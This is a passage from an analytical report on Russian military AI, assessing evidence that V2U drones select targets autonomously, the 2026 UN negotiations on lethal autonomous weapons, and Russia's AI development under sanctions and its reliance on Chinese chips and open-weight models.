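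If that description is correct, nobody could have approved a target after launch, but the drone did not necessarily choose one itself. A crew could have picked a building beforehand and given the drone its location, using the onboard computer only for navigation. That would make the V2U a semiautonomous weapon, more like a small cruise missile than a drone that finds its own targets. The V2U also has a reconnaissance version, which carries extra batteries instead of a warhead and lands by parachute. Bondar does not specify which version the drones without modems were, or how many the Ukrainians examined.

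The V2U reportedly runs YOLOv5, a widely available neural network for finding objects in images. This would let the drone choose targets as well as fly alone, by searching for vehicles, infrastructure and people. Bondar says it finds objects by their contrast, shape and motion and does not classify them, which is a little puzzling because YOLOv5 normally labels each object. Even if the V2U does label objects, a label such as "truck" would not show whose truck it was.

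Bondar describes only one attack in any detail. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route when they detected a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. She takes this as a sign that the drones selected the target themselves and decided as a group. But V2Us still had modems at the time, before the June and July interceptions, so an operator with a working connection might have redirected them. The incident therefore can't support the argument about the later drones.

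Bondar is more careful about swarming. V2Us reportedly fly in groups of six or seven, at different heights, with distinctive marks painted on their wings. She suggests that the drones might use their cameras to recognize one another by these marks, which would let them coordinate without radio, but she says this is an inference she cannot confirm.

Bondar's sources for the V2U include Ukrainian intelligence, Telegram posts and YouTube videos. Ukrainian specialists have had access to the wreckage, which gives their account considerable weight, but Ukraine is also a party to the war and has reason to draw attention to a frightening new Russian weapon. The evidence is fairly good that some V2Us flew with no human in the loop after launch. It is weaker on whether they selected their own targets, so Bondar's "likely" is about as strong a claim as the evidence supports. In her introduction, she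 drops the qualification and describes the emergence of fully autonomous weapons on the battlefield as something the war has revealed.

Better evidence might come from flight logs, or from a confirmed hit by a V2U without a modem on a vehicle that had arrived after the launch. Open sources rarely contain such evidence. In video from a drone's camera, the target grows larger in the same way whether a person or a program is steering. A successful attack usually destroys the drone's computer, so investigators mostly examine drones that failed or were shot down. Developers can also switch recognition software on or off, or replace it, without changing the hardware. Manufacturers and military units generally publish the attacks that make them look good.

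### Russia and the UN talks on LAWS

The UN's Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS first met in 2017, not in 2014 as Greene writes. Governments began discussing these weapons in informal meetings in 2014 and created the group in 2016. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision.

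Russia has used this power freely. Bondar notes that Russian officials have argued for minimal restrictions on fully autonomous weapons, while China has repeatedly stressed international limits. In September 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that resistance from the United States and Russia had put an agreement at that month's meeting in doubt. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Magnus Løvold, 2026), the experts did adopt a report, but it was heavily diluted.

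The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on November 16. Russia delayed the start in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Drawing on reporting by Politico and NPR, Stanciuc (2026) writes in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union, so the other delegations continued informally.

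Løvold, who wants a treaty, gives the most detailed account of the bargaining. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. Its supporters then gradually weakened the text to bring in Russia and the United States. Under the draft at about 2 a.m. on Saturday, states would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. The head of its delegation is said to have insisted that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to any negotiations. By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

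States therefore agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and a group of experts will report back in 2028. The decision does not specify whether the instrument will be binding.

Other countries besides Russia also stood in the way of binding rules. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, and EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules. Around 100 countries wanted such rules soon, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), an AFP report.

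With that many governments asking for a treaty, it is hard to argue that states in general still see LAWS as a future problem. Greene's other explanation, that governments avoid binding limits because they fear losing a military advantage, fits the holdouts better. AFP described Russia, the United States and Israel as big arms producers, and the Pentagon had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command a month before the conference.

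Løvold thinks the countries that want rules should now pursue them outside the convention. Russia could not veto a treaty negotiated outside it, but would not have to sign the treaty either.

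## Russian AI development under sanctions and with Chinese technology

Greene does not appear to have published anything on sanctions against Russia, its access to chips or its technology ties with China. In his Lawfare essay, he groups Russia and China as "the East" when he asks whether rival powers could still sign a nuclear treaty, but he does not discuss their relationship further. Other analysts, chiefly Bendett and Bondar, have covered these subjects.

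### Who directs Russian military AI

Katarzyna Zysk described Russia's system for developing military AI in *High Hopes Amid Hard Realities*, a 2023 study for the Defense AI Observatory (DAIO) in Hamburg. The Ministry of Defense coordinates most of the work through its Main Directorate of Innovative Development, which deals with more than 1,200 companies, universities and other bodies. The ministry also has an AI department and runs ERA, a military technology park that opened in 2018 and added an AI laboratory a year later. The Advanced Research Foundation, established in 2012, works on less proven dual-use technology, such as the Marker ground robot and an uncrewed tank called Udar. Rostec, the state arms conglomerate, does AI research through subsidiaries such as Kalashnikov.

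Sberbank, a bank and Russia's largest state-owned company working on AI, is the most influential civilian institution in the field. It makes the GigaChat language model. Its chief executive, German Gref, was responsible for the government's 2019 AI roadmap, and the bank helped draft the national AI strategy that Putin signed that October. Sberbank's military role is unclear. The U.S. Army's *Russia Benefitting in Ukraine War From AI Collaboration With U.S. Adversaries* (2025) mentions only a rumor that the bank is developing military applications.

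In November 2025, Putin called for a national headquarters to direct the use of AI across regions and industries, because the existing working groups lacked the authority to get AI adopted. By April 2026, Bondar was describing a National AI Headquarters that would rank above the ministries, and a separate AI commission under the president. Putin also wanted defense, the security services and public administration to use only AI developed in Russia.

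More central control may not help much. The Molniya drone, for example, began outside the state system. Russian officials copied the American practice of linking civilian and military research, but Zysk found no evidence that they had considered how differently innovation works under Russia's political and legal system.

### Chips, specialists and money

In April 2022, CNA (2022) predicted that sanctions and the voluntary exit of foreign companies would do lasting harm to Russian AI. Emily Kilcrease, a CNAS trade specialist, told The New York Times (2022) that export controls were "freezing Russia's technology stock where it is today."

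Chips were the most obvious weakness. Russian firms designed the Elbrus and Baikal processors, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured them. According to The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency*, TSMC stopped deliveries after the 2022 invasion, and more than 300,000 finished or partly finished Baikal processors remained in Taiwan. Both were general-purpose chips and could not have replaced Nvidia's graphics processors, which developers use to train large AI models. The Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell 'sovereign AI' abroad. Here's what it's really selling* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Russian imports of graphics processors and other AI chips were 84 percent lower in 2024 than before the invasion.

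That figure leaves out some shipments through third countries, so the real decline was probably smaller. Bondar cites 2024 reporting that Indian firms had sent Russia advanced servers containing $300 million worth of Nvidia chips and other high-performance parts. India has not joined the sanctions, and its companies could export the equipment under Indian law. Even so, Russia's national strategy puts its computing capacity at 0.073 exaflop, and the target for 2030 is 1 exaflop, or a billion billion calculations per second. Russia would need nearly 14 times its starting capacity to reach that target, and it has no domestic source of advanced chips.

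The loss of specialists is harder to measure. Bendett and the economist Aleksei Kiselev both describe a large emigration but give no figure. Russia's training targets give some idea of the shortage. In 2022, 3,048 AI specialists graduated, and the government wants 15,500 a year by 2030. But new graduates do not replace people who have already built companies. Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, gives the example of Nebius, a Dutch firm set up by Arkady Volozh, the founder of the Russian internet company Yandex. In 2025 Nebius signed a multibillion-dollar agreement to supply Microsoft with AI computing power. Kiselev argues that no company based in Russia could have won that contract, partly because of sanctions and partly because foreign clients do not want Russian state agencies to access their data.

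Russian AI development was already short of money. According to the Atlantic Council, Russia spent only 0.94 percent of its GDP on research and development in 2023, compared with 2.6 percent in China, and the government has cut civilian research since the invasion. A presidential decree sets a target of at least 2 percent by 2030. The AI strategy also projects that annual corporate investment in AI will rise from 123 billion rubles (about $1.5 billion) to 850 billion (about $11 billion), which would be difficult for companies in a war economy.

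More than 30 countries joined the United States in restricting strategic technology exports to Russia, according to CNAS (2022), and many foreign universities stopped working with Russian ones. Russia has since promoted AI projects within BRICS, the group that originally comprised Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. Most AI cooperation among its members is still bilateral.

Sanctions can't explain all of the gap. CNA pointed out that Russian technology had suffered for years from dependence on state funding, little private initiative and the departure of young specialists. Kiselev blames weak property rights and the lack of independent courts, and notes that research spending as a share of GDP has barely changed since 2010. RFE/RL (2025) adds ideological restrictions, which affect chatbots much more than drones. If these critics are right, lifting the sanctions would give Russian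 developers better chips but leave many of their other problems unsolved.

### Bendett's forecasts and the evidence since

Bendett made his best-known forecast in April 2022, in Defense One's *Russia's Artificial Intelligence Boom May Not Survive the War*. He thought sanctions, company withdrawals and emigration might "hobble domestic AI research and development for years to come." The article is less pessimistic than its headline, as Bendett expected research to continue and noted that Russian firms were trying to replace the foreign ones that had left. He also said it was hard to estimate how sanctions would affect military AI, since much of that work was classified and had little connection with private companies.

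By 2024 he was more confident that Russia would cope. In his CNAS report, he wrote that the war and sanctions were constraining AI development "to a certain extent", but that import substitution, state funding and Chinese technology would partly offset this. He expected Russia to stay behind the United States and China in the near to medium term but to keep capabilities that would cause trouble for the West. He also thought Russia was likely to use AI in commanding and managing its nuclear forces. This is close to Greene's concern, although AI could assist with many tasks in nuclear command and control without authority to launch.

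The 2022 forecast seems to have held up fairly well for large AI models. Anton Frolov, who heads generative AI at Sberbank, estimated in October 2026 that Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones and perhaps twelve behind the best American ones. He blamed limited access to advanced chips, according to Maria Feshchuk's *В Сбербанке сообщили о темпах и основных векторах развития ИИ-моделей в России* (2026). Frolov, whose employer develops such models, called the lag "not fatal". Speakers at a Russian security conference a few days earlier expected the gap to widen for lack of computing power, according to BFM.ru's *Директор по развитию ИИ в «Яндексе»* (2026). In November, Putin named electricity shortages as an obstacle, according to *Санкции оставили Россию без передовых чипов для развития ИИ* (2026), a Reuters report relayed by the Belarusian news site Charter 97.

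Kiselev goes further than any of them and says Russia is "not even a contender". He calls GigaChat a niche product for the domestic market, especially the state sector. His judgment conflicts less with Frolov's than it seems to. The Russia Program says that some of the best-known models from Sberbank and Yandex are reportedly Chinese models with additional training. A developer that adapts each new Chinese release can stay a few months behind China indefinitely without being able to build an equivalent model itself.

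The forecast that Russia's AI boom would not survive has been less accurate for military AI. Russia now mass-produces drones with simple autonomous guidance, and its soldiers use targeting software that barely existed in 2022. The U.S. Army still calls Russian deployment of AI weapons "insufficient", though that is a much weaker claim than saying the boom ended. It blames sanctions, capital flight, emigration and a military culture that resists ideas from lower ranks.

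### Why a drone needs so little computing power

A country that is bad at building large AI models can still put useful AI in its weapons, because the two tasks need very different hardware. To train a large language model, engineers run enormous amounts of text through it and repeatedly adjust billions of parameters, the numbers that determine its output. They usually spread this work over thousands of advanced processors, which must constantly exchange results. The Russia Program concludes that Russian companies can fine-tune existing models on small clusters of chips but cannot train large ones from scratch.

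A network that finds vehicles in drone video may have only a few million parameters. Developers can train it on much less powerful hardware, often starting from a free model that already recognizes common objects. The network needs no further training once it is in the drone, where it only processes each video frame as it arrives.

The processing has to happen on board, Bondar explains, because jamming would cut the drone off from a remote server. A small drone cannot carry or power the most advanced processors, so Russia would have to use weaker ones even if it could buy any chip. Ukrainian investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin developer kits, small commercial computers for robots and cameras, in a Shahed-136 and a V2U. Better chips still help, since a drone with a slow processor may react too late to a moving target.

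Export controls on data-center chips do little to keep Russian drones from tracking vehicles. They should matter more for software that analyzes intelligence reports or predicts an enemy's next move, because it requires larger models. Russian military writers rate Russia's progress in text analysis far below its progress in image recognition, which fits this explanation, though analyzing language is also harder than spotting vehicles.

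### What China supplies

China's role is easy to misjudge because a chip designed by a company in one country may be sold to Russia by a company in another. Bondar examined a Ukrainian military intelligence database of parts recovered from Russian weapons and identified 705 that could support AI in drones: 465 processors, 122 memory units and 118 sensors. American companies accounted for about 57 percent of the processors, 69 percent of the memory and 38 percent of the sensors. Chinese companies accounted for less than 9 percent of the total.

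These percentages are based on where each manufacturer has its headquarters, so an American company's chip counts as American even if it reaches Russia through a Chinese dealer. Bondar considers China the main channel for such parts. After the invasion, direct exports to Russia from Western and allied countries fell sharply, while shipments from China and Hong Kong grew. The count leaves out motors, batteries and airframes, so it doesn't show how much of a whole drone is Chinese. It also doesn't measure how many of each part Russia can buy.

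The U.S. Army also cites trade data showing a significant rise in Chinese exports of electronics and other dual-use goods to Russia. Such data is good evidence that the goods crossed the border but weaker evidence of how they were used, because the same processor can go into a drone, a factory machine or a security camera.

Ukrainian intelligence makes stronger claims. In June 2025, Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service said that Chinese companies were providing both the hardware and the AI software that Russia was using to adapt its drones. The Army paper also cites a claim by Ukrainian military intelligence that a smaller version of the Shahed relies mainly on Chinese AI technology. Ukraine can examine the wreckage, but it also wants other governments to put pressure on Beijing. The claim may be true of the small Shahed, but the military agency's own database shows that Chinese technology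 is not typical of the AI-related parts in Russian drones. China denies giving Russia direct military support. Sales of dual-use parts by private dealers would not necessarily contradict that denial, but it would be much harder to reconcile with a Chinese firm knowingly supplying targeting software for weapons.

Chinese AI models are easier to trace. Many are open-weight, so anyone can download the parameters and run or modify the model on their own computers. T-Bank, a Russian bank, built its T-Pro 2.0 model on Qwen 3 from the Chinese company Alibaba, and says that starting from an existing model can cut costs by up to 90 percent. The Moscow Times' *Russian Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Demand Surges* (2026), citing the newspaper Kommersant, reports that Russian companies are rapidly increasing their use of Chinese models. The companies like the low price and being able to keep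 the models on Russian infrastructure.

According to Bondar, Russian developers also adapt Chinese and Western open-weight models, including Qwen, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral, for government and military use. This is hard to reconcile with Putin's demand for purely domestic AI in defense. Russia's first federal AI law, which took effect on September 1, 2026, avoids a similar conflict for large models by creating two categories. A "sovereign" model must be fully reproducible and under a Russian developer's control throughout its life, while a "national" model may contain foreign open-license components. A modified Chinese model could presumably qualify as national if it met the law's other conditions.

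Joint research is the least clear part of the relationship. Putin ordered Sberbank to expand its AI work with Chinese partners, in January 2025 according to Bondar and in 2024 according to the U.S. Army. The Army notes that the joint projects do not specifically address Russia's needs in Ukraine. Huawei has worked with Russian universities and companies since 2014, and Rostec has sent engineering students to China to study AI for aircraft engines and robotics. In February 2024, officials from the two countries discussed "doctrinal approaches" to military AI. Outsiders have little information for judging those talks. *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025) reports that China has not published a strategic document on military uses of AI, while Russia's Ministry of Defense adopted a concept for them in 2022.

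### Dependence on China or a self-sufficient drone industry

The Russia Program argues that sanctions and the drive for technological sovereignty have shifted Russia's dependence from the United States to China. Technological sovereignty means being able to make and run important technology without foreign suppliers. Bondar describes Russia's attempt to achieve this for drones. Under a draft strategy, Russia would make about 130,000 uncrewed aircraft a year by 2030 and 350,000 by 2035, and Russian companies would meet at least 75 percent of national demand by the end of the decade. The strategy also calls for domestic engines, flight controllers, navigation equipment and software, and for about 200 more organizations to join the 220 that already make drone components.

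Bondar's own component data is the best reason to doubt these plans. Russia can design airframes, assemble drones in large numbers and change them quickly when Ukrainian defenses improve, but it does not make the processors that let the drones recognize a target. Although much of the industry wants to become self-sufficient, it is not self-sufficient in electronics.

The argument that Russia depends on China also has limits. China could withhold the next version of a model but could not switch off a copy that a Russian company has already downloaded. Chips are different because Russia needs new ones to replace every drone it loses. In May 2026, Sberbank said it was looking for Chinese chips to power GigaChat, which would extend that dependence from drones to data centers.

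China may not sell Russia everything it wants. In 2022, Bendett doubted that China could replace the Western products Russia had lost, and CNAS warned that open support for Russia could endanger China's chip ambitions. The Chinese manufacturers SMIC and Hua Hong were later unwilling to produce Russia's Elbrus and Baikal processors because they feared American sanctions. Bendett's doubts have held up better for hardware than for software, where Chinese open-weight models have filled more of the gap than he expected. American export controls also make it hard for China to obtain advanced chips, which leaves its companies with fewer to spare for Russia.
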